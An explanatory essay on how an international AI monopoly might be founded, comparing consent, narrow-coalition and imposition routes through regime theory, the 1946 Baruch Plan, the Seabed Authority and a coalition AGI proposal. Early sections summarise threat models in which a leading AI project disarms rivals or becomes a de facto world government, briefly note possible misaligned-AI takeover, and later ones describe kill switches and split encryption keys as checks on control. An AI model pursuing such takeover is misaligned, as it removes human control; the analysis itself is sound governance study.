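# How the founding route of an AI monopoly shapes its legitimacy and durability

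## What an AI monopoly is, and the three ways one could be founded

An AI monopoly exists when only one body is allowed to build, or is able to build, the most advanced artificial intelligence. The body could be a treaty organisation, a group of allied governments, a single government or a company. No such monopoly exists as of December 2026. AI governance researchers discuss the possibility because some think the first project to reach a high enough level of AI could end up in control of everyone else, whether or not anyone had planned it. If that happened, or if governments deliberately created a monopoly to prevent it, the way the monopoly was founded might still matter decades later, because it could affect whether other countries accept the body's authority and how long the body lasts.

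Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no settled definition. The philosopher William MacAskill uses a demanding one in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies how societies might handle the arrival of AGI. He defines AGI as AI that can do essentially every economically useful task a human can do, at any level of expertise, for less money than the human would cost. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human minds at nearly all intellectual work, and MacAskill treats it as the next thing an AGI project would build.

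A monopoly over these systems can be legal or factual. In a legal monopoly, other states may be able to train frontier models but have agreed not to. It lasts as long as they stay in the agreement and either keep to it or face inspectors who can catch them cheating. In a factual monopoly, nobody else can keep up, so the holder doesn't need their agreement. It ends when a rival catches up or steals the model's weights, which are the numbers that training produces and that anyone with enough hardware can run. MacAskill accepts either kind. He thinks most of the gains from an international project come from its having a "de facto or de jure monopoly on the development of AGI" while also keeping the leading country from becoming a dictatorship.

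### The frontier in December 2026

No treaty gives anyone the exclusive right to develop frontier AI, and no developer is so far ahead that the rest have dropped out. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the frontier as largely a contest among three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra judged in June that the three had stayed within a few months of one another for a couple of years (*Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra, 2026).

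Chinese developers are some months behind American ones, though estimates of the gap vary with who is measuring and how. In October the state-run China Daily put the performance gap between the two countries' best models at around 3 percent, the lowest on record (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026). In late November, Ahmed warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) that export controls and other pressures could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. These figures conflict less than they seem to, because the first measures performance and the second measures time. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University, quoted in Chan and Castillo's *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), calls the gap "narrow and fragile".

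How China's developers are organised matters as much for a monopoly as how far behind they are. Gul counts dozens of Chinese companies with competitive models, including a hedge fund's side project (DeepSeek), a university spin-off (Z.ai) and a food-delivery giant (Meituan). A legal monopoly that included China would have to stop all of these companies, while a factual monopoly would have to stay ahead of them all. Control over chips might not be enough to keep them behind, because Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese hardware. Within weeks of its release, LongCat reached the top three on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, although rankings there reflect customer demand more than how close a model is to the frontier.

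### Why some expect one body to end up in control

The expectation that this close race will have a single winner rests on a feedback loop in which AI does AI research and so speeds up the work that produces better AI. Researchers call the loop an intelligence explosion when it runs fast and far. Cotra points out that it would turn a small lead in time into a large lead in capability. If C(t) is the leader's capability at time t, and a rival follows the same path d months later, the gap between them is C(t) − C(t − d). This gap stays the same while progress is steady and widens when progress speeds up, even though the rival is still d months behind. If research ran ten times as fast as before, a three-month lead would equal thirty months of progress at the old pace.

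Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) extends the reasoning to political control. If developers solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the aims chosen for them, somebody still has to choose those aims. The obvious candidate is the project's governing board, which would have the final say wherever the AI's written principles were unclear or needed changing. By default, the board would control both the AGI and the later systems the project built.

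Suppose an intelligence explosion quickly turns AGI into superintelligence. Unless others checked the project in time, it would gain a decisive lead, an advantage so large that no other actor or group could stop it. Forethought's admittedly speculative examples of what the project could then do include automating more than 99 percent of the economy, disarming every other military power without bloodshed, and using sabotage, persuasion or force to keep rivals from building superintelligence. The project would determine what happened to the world. It might give power back, for example by publishing the model, but it would be free not to. In that sense, the first AGI project could become a de facto world government.

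The conclusion depends on three properties of the intelligence explosion: how fast it goes, how long it can continue, and how far the project can run it without outside help. Forethought thinks an intelligence explosion is fairly likely, but says only that the evidence cannot rule out extreme values for these three properties, which is much weaker than a forecast. It also says that bottlenecks might instead slow progress until competitors caught up, misaligned AI might take over, or governments might coordinate a response. Forethought published the note as work in progress, from a line of research it does not plan to continue.

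Forethought considers a private company less likely to become a world government than a national project or a consortium of governments, because the company's own state starts with far more hard power and can monitor and seize it. A national project has no state above it, but foreign governments could threaten war or withhold parts needed for chipmaking until it shared its model. A consortium would be harder to restrain because it would have more hard power and fewer potential adversaries, and could contain the whole semiconductor supply chain.

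*Paths to extreme power concentration*, by the pseudonymous writer nonplus (2026), ranks the dangers similarly. It estimates a chance of about 23 percent that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that alignment works. Routes led only by the head of an AI company make up about 8 percentage points of that, and most of the risk involves a head of government. These numbers are gut estimates combined with a simple model, and the essay comes from Forethought's own newsletter, so it offers little independent confirmation. The estimate also covers something narrower than an AI monopoly, because a treaty body answerable to a hundred states could hold a monopoly without giving so few people control.

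Naam (2026), in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, rejects the premise. He argues that frontier AI is not a natural monopoly, a market that tends to go to one supplier because one can serve it more cheaply than several. He wants capability spread widely and regards concentrated power as the greatest risk. Many firms were competing at the frontier in 2026, which fits his view but doesn't settle the matter, because the feedback loop that Cotra and Forethought describe would change the conditions that let many firms compete. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also named concentrated power as one of two developments that could derail AI progress, as Revell (2026) reported in *Sam Altman identifies two biggest risks facing AI's future*.

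### The three founding routes

On the *consent route*, states found the monopoly through a treaty open to all states, including rivals, before anyone has won the AI race. On the *narrow-coalition route*, a few states set the terms and admit others later, as in MacAskill's plan for an American-led project with nine founding members. On the *imposition route*, a leader gains a decisive lead and dictates terms to everyone else.

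The three routes differ in how much they rely on law and on fact. A monopoly founded by consent is legal from the start but may never exist in fact, because several members would still have the skills to build frontier AI on their own. An imposed monopoly starts as a fact, and its holder can write the law afterwards or do without it. A narrow coalition relies on both, because its rules bind only its members and it has to hold back outsiders by staying ahead of them, controlling what they need, or paying them not to compete.

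The three routes derive from *Regime dynamics* (Young, 1982), which sorts international regimes by origin into spontaneous, negotiated and imposed orders. International regimes are the sets of principles, rules and procedures that govern how states deal with one another in a particular area, such as trade or fisheries. *The Study of International Regimes* (Levy, Young and Zurn, 1995) defines the three types more fully. A spontaneous regime emerges as participants' expectations converge, without conscious effort on their part. A negotiated regime results from deliberate bargaining over terms that all parties can accept. An imposed regime is one that a powerful actor prefers and gets others to accept. Imposition need not involve force, and Levy and colleagues allow for a benign version in which leading states supply an arrangement that benefits others as well as themselves.

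The consent route creates a negotiated order, and the imposition route creates an imposed one. The narrow-coalition route is partly both, because its founders bargain with one another and then impose the result on everyone else. Levy and colleagues anticipate this case, saying that the power behind an imposed regime may be "a small coalition of powerful actors". Distinguishing a narrow coalition from a treaty open to all is useful in practice because, as Young notes, the costs of reaching a negotiated settlement rise rapidly with the size of the group.

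Spontaneous orders are excluded for a different reason. A legal monopoly cannot arise spontaneously, because the other parties have to give something up knowingly. A factual monopoly could begin that way, if one developer pulled ahead in a race that nobody designed. But on Forethought's account, the winner would then have to choose whether to share the technology, bargain over it or shut others out. That choice is the founding, because it sets the terms on which everyone else lives with the developer's lead.

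Young's categories are still in use. The conference memo *International Order* divides explanations of where international orders come from into spontaneous and intentional ones, and divides the intentional ones into negotiated ones and hegemonic ones, in which a dominant actor imposes the order. But Levy and colleagues expect most regimes to show traces of all three processes, and a treaty that every state has signed may still reflect threats from the strongest states. The categories also fit AI imperfectly, because a regime is a set of rules, whereas an AI monopoly would also be an organisation with staff, data centres and a product that might let it enforce the rules without its members' help.

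### Legitimacy and durability

Arguments about international bodies often confuse two meanings of legitimacy, which Buchanan and Keohane (2006) separate in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*. An institution has *normative legitimacy* when it has the right to rule, which includes making rules and penalising disobedience. It has *sociological legitimacy* when people widely believe that it has this right. Disputes over the World Trade Organization, their example, are usually about whether it has the right to rule, not about what the public believes. A claim of normative legitimacy therefore needs a moral standard, and people dispute which standard to use. Buchanan and Keohane consider the consent of states, the consent of democratic states and global democracy, and find each inadequate. They also argue that the standard should require less than full justice, because people disagree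 too much about justice for a stricter test to win an institution coordinated support, and because progress toward justice itself depends on effective institutions.

*Durability* is how long an institution survives while keeping its members and doing its job. An organisation that every important member ignores has not endured in this sense, even if it still has a headquarters. Young identifies three sources of pressure on an existing regime: internal contradictions, shifts in the underlying distribution of power, and outside forces. Buchanan and Keohane give a reason to expect legitimacy to help an institution withstand these pressures. Support based on moral reasons may last when interests change or threats lose their credibility, while support based only on interest or fear can vanish. Their argument is a tentative conjecture about motives, not supported by measurements.

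An arrangement can have either legitimacy or durability without the other. During the Bosnian war of the 1990s, the warring parties signed one truce after another. Judged by consent alone, the truces had a respectable claim to be obeyed, yet Levy and colleagues use them to illustrate "dead letter regimes", whose written rules do not shape what anyone expects. Levy and colleagues class the superpowers' spheres of influence after the Second World War as a tacit regime, which states observed without any formal agreement. These spheres lasted some four decades, although the people of Eastern Europe had never consented to them and Soviet troops had to crush an uprising in Hungary in 1956 and invade Czechoslovakia in 1968.

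### Where the routes part

Much of the disagreement about the routes comes down to four questions, one of which is whether a dominant power can bind itself. A narrow coalition needs its strongest member to accept limits that it could later abandon. Defenders of this route appeal to strategic restraint, in which a strong state limits its own power through institutions so that weaker states will cooperate. A leader that already has a decisive lead would find it harder to bind itself, because nobody could hold it to a promise. States that found a monopoly by consent hope to avoid the problem by agreeing before anyone has won.

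Another question is whether members can change the founding terms later. Countries that join a coalition after its founding must follow rules they did not write, unless the rules include a way to revise them. Levy and colleagues expect regimes with a working revision procedure to learn and adapt. They expect regimes without one to be brittle when outside conditions change, and AI would change those conditions faster than most things have.

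The remaining questions matter most for the imposition route. One is whether imposed arrangements last, or whether the losers wait to challenge them once the balance of power shifts. The other is whether people accept an institution because of its origin or its results. If results matter more, a leader that seized control could earn acceptance later by sharing the benefits generously. If origin matters more, no amount of generosity would make up for the seizure, and a treaty might be worth a slow, quarrelsome negotiation.

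## The case for founding it by general consent

Supporters of the consent route argue on moral grounds that everyone should have a say in an AI monopoly's terms, because the monopoly would put everyone at risk. They also make the practical argument that rivals who helped write the rules would have less reason to cheat, race or attack. Supporters often conflate the two, but the moral argument requires agreement from almost every government, while the practical one mainly requires it from the few states that could build frontier AI themselves or sabotage someone else's.

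Most governments have had little say in international AI governance so far. UN Geneva (2025) cites a UN finding that 118 countries belonged to none of the significant international AI governance initiatives of recent years, and that only seven, all of them developed, belonged to every one. Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* makes the moral argument: "More people, not fewer, need a say before consequential decisions are made." *Introducing the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI* makes a practical argument, predicting that states left out of drafting a treaty "would refuse to comply with the extremely strict bans" it would need. It calls for an assembly of governments to write the charter.

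### What current proposals would set up

The Millennium Project (2026), a futures-research network, promotes the recommendations of an expert panel that reported to the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio sat on the panel, according to *AGI Governance and the United Nations* (Glenn, 2025). The recommendations include a special session on AGI and a UN Framework Convention. This type of treaty sets shared objectives and leaves most binding detail for later, and would not create a monopoly.

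Two draft treaties go further and would each give one international body the power to decide who may train large models, which amounts to a legal monopoly over permission to train them. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would create an International Superintelligence Agency. Each member state would have one vote in the agency's conference. The agency would also have a 15-seat council, with five seats reserved for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten filled by election. Most council decisions would need a simple majority, and no state would have a veto.

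The other draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the council would start with two members, the United States and China, and either could block a decision. Other countries would join the agreement over time, and some might join the council.

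Both drafts ban training runs that use more than 10^24 floating-point operations (arithmetic steps), about a quarter of what DeepSeek's R1 model needed. Neither draft sets up a joint laboratory, though Scher and colleagues list "a globally-monitored AI development project" among the possible conditions for lifting the ban.

These proposals don't assume that rivals trust each other. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that a pact could work through agreed warning signs and enforceable brakes. Scher and colleagues propose stationing American and Chinese inspectors at training sites and requiring written approval from both for any run above 10^22 operations.

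Rivals could also cooperate without a monopoly. Under Plan A, a 2026 proposal described in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the United States and China would each regulate their own companies and inspect the other's. If the deal broke down, kill switches would let each side destroy the other's newly built computing hardware. Advocates of a monopoly therefore have to show what it would add to mutual inspection.

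Governments have agreed to much less. In September 2026 the United States and China set up a dialogue on AI (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They committed to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and to open a channel for reporting incidents, according to official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The American statement refers to AI as "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for it, while the Chinese one uses AI.

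### Decision costs and exploitation costs

The two draft treaties differ most in how many members must agree before the body can act. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock analysed that choice in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), and Eric Posner and Alan Sykes applied similar reasoning to international organisations in 2014.

Suppose a body has N members and needs k of them to agree to a decision. Exploitation costs, E(k), are what a member expects to lose from decisions made against its will. At most N − k members can oppose a decision that passes, so these costs fall as k rises, and under unanimity no member can be outvoted.

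Decision costs, D(k), are the time and concessions it takes to collect k votes. They rise with k, partly because each additional vote required is another chance for a refusal. If each of the UN's 193 members independently had a 99 percent chance of accepting a proposal, all of them would accept it only about 14 percent of the time. Real governments bargain and copy one another, so this figure illustrates only the direction of the effect. Unanimity also lets each member demand concessions for its vote, because the proposal fails without it.

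The best threshold minimises D(k) + E(k). It lies roughly where requiring one more vote would add as much to decision costs as it would remove from exploitation costs. A high threshold makes it easier for a government to join, because it can be confident of blocking whatever it fears most, but acting becomes harder because every other member can block too. Both dangers are greater with an AI monopoly, since an outvoted member could lose control of its future and a few months of deadlock could let a secret project get ahead. The theory doesn't establish which danger is greater.

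Under Scher and colleagues' draft, a deadlock over whether to approve a large training run stops the run, so the veto favours caution. But a deadlock over tightening the rules eventually leaves the looser rules in place, because although the director-general can lower the training limit at once, the change lapses after thirty days unless both powers approve it. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. Unless their ban on research stopped that trend, a limit fixed at 10^24 operations would, after a year, allow models that would have taken 3 × 10^24 at the start. Either power could therefore weaken the treaty by refusing to update it. The majority rule in the other draft would prevent this, but only by letting the council outvote Washington or Beijing.

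A right to leave can also reassure nervous members. Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) argues that governments will prefer an agreement with a plausible exit, because their views of AI's risks and benefits may change quickly. It recommends a notice period of four months, about the time the fastest frontier data centre took to build. If a non-member started building enough capacity to catch up, members could withdraw from the treaty and its limit in time to stay ahead. A right to leave suits a ban better than a joint laboratory, because once a laboratory had a decisive lead, a country that left would still be subject to whatever the laboratory did.

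### The American atomic plan of 1946

The United States once proposed giving a comparable monopoly to an international body. In March 1946 a committee led by Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, a former head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, completed a plan for controlling atomic energy. *The Beginnings of the Cold War* recounts that the plan, known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report, proposed an authority with a worldwide monopoly over the field's "dangerous elements."

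Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, presented a revised version to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946) proposed that the authority own or manage all potentially dangerous atomic activities, license and inspect the rest, and have the sole right to research atomic explosives. Baruch also wanted it to lead the world in atomic knowledge, which would have given it a monopoly in practice as well as in law. He argued that exclusive rights would simplify inspection, because a dangerous plant run by anyone else would be illegal and therefore an obvious warning. The authority would spread its plants and stockpiles around the world.

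In return, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and share its knowledge, but only in stages and only once the control system was working. Baruch also insisted on automatic punishment. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements," he told the commission. He warned that a country that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, too soon for extended debate. The plan therefore required the great powers to agree to the treaty founding the authority, but it let none of them veto punishment for breaking the authority's rules.

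Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June with a *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (Gromyko, 1946). According to an Australian cable, signatories would promise not to use or make atomic weapons and would destroy all stocks within three months, while a committee would work on policing and sanctions (Australian Delegation, United Nations, 1946).

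The two plans put the same steps in opposite orders. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have accepted foreign inspection and given up its bomb project while the United States still had bombs, whereas under Gromyko's, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone had agreed how to detect cheating. Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, called the Soviet plan "thoroughly disingenuous" in *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State* and said that it obscured the basic issue, inspection.

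Moscow later made a partial concession. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies, according to the historian David Holloway in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. But the inspectors would have worked within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

On 30 December the commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. According to the Australian delegation's cable that day, Gromyko objected that the report left control outside the Security Council system, in effect rewrote the UN Charter's veto rules, and failed to put prohibition first. The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it. The General Assembly endorsed the majority's plan by 40 votes to 6 in November 1948. Ten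 months later, President Truman announced that the Soviet Union had tested a bomb.

The risk of exploitation partly explains why the Soviet Union refused the Baruch Plan. It expected to lose most votes by wide margins, so it had little reason to give up its veto over punishment. But keeping the veto might not have saved the plan. Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the failure "overdetermined" and say the American administration had also lost hope by mid-1946. The episode is a poor test of the claim that rivals keep rules they helped write, because the commission worked mainly from an American draft.

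Zaidi and Dafoe caution against drawing too much from one case, and list differences from nuclear technology that make agreement on AI look harder. Nuclear programmes are easier to detect than AI programmes. Extra nuclear weapons also add little once a country can retaliate after any attack, whereas nobody has identified a point at which more AI stops bringing a strategic advantage. In favour of agreement, they think today's great powers have less sharply opposed interests and know more about one another.

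### The International Seabed Authority

States founded a monopoly over deep-sea mining by treaty before anyone was mining commercially. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea declares minerals beyond national waters the common heritage of mankind and lets only the International Seabed Authority grant rights to them. Developing countries wanted equal votes, and the treaty gives each member state one vote in the Authority's assembly and each of the council's 36 members one vote in the council.

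The United States voted against the convention. President Reagan had demanded in January 1982 that members' influence reflect their interests and financial contributions, but he also objected to compulsory technology transfer and to amendments that could bind the country without the Senate's approval.

A further agreement in 1994 met many of these objections. It kept equal votes but divided the council into chambers, including one each for major consumers of the minerals, the largest investors and developing countries. When consensus fails, an important decision needs two-thirds of the council, and a majority in any chamber can block it. The agreement also guarantees the United States a council seat if it joins.

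Developing countries' refusal to accept weighted voting therefore only partly explains why the United States stayed out. Those countries kept votes equal, but the Clinton administration accepted the chambers as a substitute and signed the 1994 agreement, which the Senate has never approved. A leading state's legislature can withhold approval even when its negotiators are satisfied with the protections against being outvoted.

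The International Seabed Authority now has about 170 members, but the United States doesn't recognise its monopoly over mining in international waters. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for such mining under a 1980 American law. The parallel with AI is loose, because staying out of the seabed regime has done the United States little harm. Staying out of an AI monopoly could harm a country far more, though a country leading in AI could also gain far more by refusing to join.

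### Speed and the leader's membership

The seabed negotiations began in 1973, and the convention took effect in 1994. AI developers measure their leads in months, so critics can fairly say that such a treaty would come too late. They also doubt that the leader would sign. In Forethought's comparison of possible projects, MacAskill considers a UN-led project more legitimate than an American-led coalition and more likely to include China. But he expects it to be less feasible, to require more concessions to authoritarian governments and to risk stalemate in the Security Council.

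The best reply is that leaving out a capable rival may save time without ending the race. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. An American-Chinese agreement without worldwide enforcement might last a couple of years before the next developer caught up. On these figures, Chinese participation is worth a considerable delay. Negotiators could shorten that delay by starting with the two powers and admitting others later, which is why Scher and colleagues limit the number of parties that must approve changes.

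This reply preserves the practical argument but gives up much of the moral one, because two governments would write the rules for everybody and the remaining states could only accept or refuse them. The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI rejects that arrangement, yet its president, Guerreschi, describes a campaign to persuade people with influence over Trump's AI policy. This suggests that even advocates of a charter written by all states think the leader has to move first.

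The reply also works only if the leader fears uncontrolled AI more than it values winning. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would lose its technological lead under their agreement, and that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to accept a halt. Zaidi and Dafoe found that extreme proposals can gain official support quickly when a technology looks dangerous enough, although that support can be tenuous. The consent route is therefore most plausible after a frightening event and least plausible while the leader expects to win safely.

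### Consent under threat of exclusion

A country might sign because refusing would be worse. Under *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty*, states that stay out couldn't own or operate AI chips that might contribute to superintelligence. According to its annotations, the draft is this strict because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties but failed to stop India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea from getting nuclear weapons, and a ban on superintelligence might not survive even one such exception. Scher and colleagues would add sanctions and, if necessary, other means of disrupting a forbidden project.

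According to *Atomic Energy Control*, a newspaper report from August 1946, Gromyko said that no country could rightly or lawfully insist that others accept its plan or get no convention at all. An excluded state might make the same complaint today. International law is less strict than he suggested. Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties voids a treaty obtained by the unlawful threat or use of force. Developing countries wanted economic and political pressure to count too, but the conference that adopted the convention in 1969 only condemned such pressure in a separate declaration, so a state that signed to keep its chip supply would probably be bound.

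The moral weight of a state's consent depends on what would happen to it if it refused. If the founders only withhold the benefits of a new joint laboratory, a state that refuses stays roughly where it was, although it may fall behind. If they cut off chips that it could previously buy, it is worse off than if nobody had proposed a treaty. Political scientists call the ability to put others in that position go-it-alone power. The founders could defend the cut-off on safety grounds, since unmonitored chips would endanger everyone, but that defence relies on the danger rather than on consent, so it would equally justify restricting a country that never signed.

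A government's signature would mean more if it had a say in the drafting. If it could amend the text, see its rivals accept the same inspections and later vote on changes, it would have accepted the terms to some extent, even if staying out would have hurt it. A government given a finished treaty and a deadline signs mostly to avoid a penalty, and it may leave once the founders can no longer impose one.

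## The case for founding it with a narrow coalition and widening later

A narrow coalition could start work on an AI monopoly while most governments were still deciding what they thought of it. Supporters accept that letting a few states write the rules gives most countries less say than a treaty open to all. In return, they expect faster agreement and a better chance that the leading country takes part.

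The most detailed plan of this kind is MacAskill's, which Forethought published in January 2026. He calls the project "Intelsat for AGI", after the satellite organisation that the United States and its partners founded in 1964. He puts political feasibility first among his requirements, ahead of the monopoly and the limits on the leading country. He wants the monopoly, even a short one, so that the project could pause for a few months at a dangerous moment without a competitor overtaking it.

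### The nine founders

Five of the founders are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which form the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. They already have arrangements for sharing sensitive information, which a project at risk of theft would need. The other four are the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea and Japan, which MacAskill includes because advanced chips depend on them. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Germany's Zeiss supplies their optics. South Korean companies make most of the specialised memory in AI chips, and Japanese companies provide many of the chemicals and tools that chip factories use.

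Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, but MacAskill leaves it off the list because he thinks this would make China more likely to join. According to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a newsletter edition of the plan, Taiwan could still invest under the name Chinese Taipei, perhaps at a discount in return for providing factories. China isn't a founder either, because MacAskill presumes the United States would refuse to include it, but the project would encourage it to join.

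MacAskill calls the coalition's membership "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", and the nine founders have only about 9 percent of the world's people. He rates the coalition as more feasible than a UN-led project but less legitimate, and he warns that China's absence could lead to racing or conflict. He defends it on the grounds that the alternative may be one country deciding everything. He expects a coalition to restrain each government more than an American-only project would, share benefits more formally and perhaps build a larger lead, though it would also be more bureaucratic and might have more trouble keeping secrets.

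The United States would have 52 percent of the votes, although major decisions would need wider support. It would also share the costs with its partners, attract foreign researchers and get priority access to scarce chips. If these benefits didn't persuade the United States to join, the other democracies could bargain as a bloc. They could threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment from it, sell that equipment to China or start a rival project, much as European governments backed Airbus to compete with Boeing.

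MacAskill admits that such threats are far from likely today. He expects governments to act differently if they believe AGI is close, and he thinks the threats may not need to be very credible because the coalition would ask little of the United States. But demands that the US government would accept without much pressure may be too mild to restrain it.

Since first writing the plan, MacAskill has become more hesitant about it. Forethought gives two reasons: an intelligence explosion driven by software alone may be fairly muted, and ordinary commercial incentives may lead companies to solve alignment. Both reasons weaken the case for any monopoly, whichever route its founders take.

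### Rules for members and outsiders

Members would agree to stop training frontier models outside the project. Under the draft treaty, a member could train a model with more than 10^27 floating-point operations only if the project approved and could check that the model wasn't gaining the ability to automate AI research. This limit is a thousand times higher than the one in the two draft treaties that would ban superintelligence. MacAskill's project would eventually build superintelligence. It would contract the work to one or more AI companies and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen.

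A country could stay out of the project and remain "in good standing" if it had verifiably kept to the training limit and had not hacked or otherwise attacked members. It would get cheap, restricted access to the project's models, the right to trade in AI products and a promise that nobody would use the project's AI to violate its sovereignty. Countries in good standing would also share a tenth of the project's equity, half of it divided equally and half by population. If 184 countries qualified, the equal half would give each of them about 0.03 percent of the project. Countries that lost good standing would lose all AI-related trade.

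MacAskill wants outsiders to gain enough that they have little reason to steal model weights, race or threaten war. But the project would vote on who was in good standing, so outsiders' benefits would depend on a body over which they had very little influence.

### Protection against the leading member

Half of the project's data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of all nine founders would have access to kill switches, which they could use if the United States tried to seize the data centres after creating AGI. Forethought concedes that the United States might not accept this and offers a milder version, in which each founder owns a share of the chips and can destroy only its own. If the United States owned half the chips, that half would keep running after a seizure. Under the stronger version, however, one nervous or compromised government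 might be able to shut down everything.

The project would also encrypt the model weights so that nobody could unlock them unless two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, agreed. Forethought suggests Shamir's secret sharing, a cryptographic method for splitting a secret among several holders. To split a key K, the project would choose random numbers a₁ to a₅ and form the polynomial

f(x) = K + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵.

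Each founder would receive one point on this curve. Any six points determine the curve and therefore the key, f(0). Five points fit every possible key equally well, so five founders could learn nothing about it from their points. The United States would need five partners to unlock the weights, and any six partners could unlock them without it.

Splitting the key protects stored copies better than models in use. The computers running a model need its weights in usable form, so whoever controlled a data centre might be able to copy them. A kill switch could stop the data centre, but it couldn't delete a copy already moved elsewhere.

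The terms would be temporary. Members would have to agree on permanent arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. If necessary, a committee of experts would decide when the project had reached AGI. MacAskill borrows this step from Intelsat. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, Intelsat's members quickly accepted interim terms that favoured the United States in return for a promise to renegotiate, began talks in 1969 and put definitive agreements into effect in 1973. Interim terms let founders begin before they have settled everything. But countries that join later may have little bargaining power five years after AGI, because by then the project could have superintelligence and a decisive lead.

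### Why start small

Small groups agree more easily. If, as assumed earlier, each state has a 99 percent chance of accepting a proposal, nine states would all accept it about 91 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent for all UN members. Founders can also choose partners that already want much the same thing, so the real difference is larger.

Starting small may also lead to stricter rules. *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, a 1998 article by the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom, observes that many international organisations begin with far fewer members than their designers eventually want. Its rational-choice explanation is that admitting states in sequence, starting with the keenest, can produce deeper cooperation than admitting them all at once. Cooperation is deeper when members change their behaviour more.

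Suppose, as a simplified example, that five states want different depths of cooperation, rated 9, 8, 6, 3 and 1. If all five found the organisation together and decide by majority, they will probably settle on 6, because three states want at least that much and three want no more. If the two keenest states found it alone, they might settle on 8 and then admit the others. If a simple majority can then change the rules, the three newcomers will outvote the founders and lower the depth to 6. If a change needs a two-thirds majority, the newcomers' three votes out of five will fall short and the depth will stay at 8.

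The advantage of starting small therefore depends on whether the founders can protect their terms from later members. MacAskill's draft treaty requires two-thirds of the votes for an amendment. Such protection would also make bad founding terms hard to correct, a serious drawback when the founders are writing rules for a technology they don't yet understand.

The example also assumes that the less enthusiastic states choose to join at 8, and they may not. In 1970 the six members of the European Economic Community agreed on the outline of a common fisheries policy, including access to one another's waters, on the day they opened membership talks with Britain, Ireland, Denmark and Norway. All four had large fishing interests and no vote on the policy. Three joined anyway, but Norwegian voters rejected membership in 1972, partly because of fishing. Norway could refuse and still trade with the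 Community on good terms. A country facing an AI monopoly might have no comparable alternative.

### Go-it-alone power

In *Ruling the World* (2000), the political scientist Lloyd Gruber argues that states sometimes join an organisation even though its creation has made them worse off. The founders may have go-it-alone power, meaning they would benefit from cooperating even if others stayed out. Once the founders go ahead, the others can no longer keep the situation they preferred. They join because being left out would be worse still, and they stay for the same reason.

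The following payoffs, invented for illustration, show the argument with three states. A higher number is better for the state.

| Outcome | State A | State B | State C | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No project | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| A and B proceed without C | 14 | 13 | 4 | 31 |
| C joins on A and B's terms | 15 | 14 | 6 | 35 |
| A deal that needed C's approval from the start | 12 | 12 | 11 | 35 |

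A and B both do better with a project than without one, so they go ahead with or without C's approval. C then gets 4 if it stays out and 6 if it joins, so it joins voluntarily. The total rises, but C is still 4 points worse off than it was without the project. If A and B had needed C's approval at the start, C would have refused anything below 10. The last row shows one deal that all three could have accepted, with the same total divided more evenly.

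More generally, let s be C's payoff before the project, e its payoff if excluded and m its payoff as a member. C joins when m is greater than e, but it gains from the project only when m is greater than s. Joining is evidence that C is better off as a member than excluded, but not that the project has made it better off than before. So a long list of members can't show by itself that a coalition has benefited the states that joined later.

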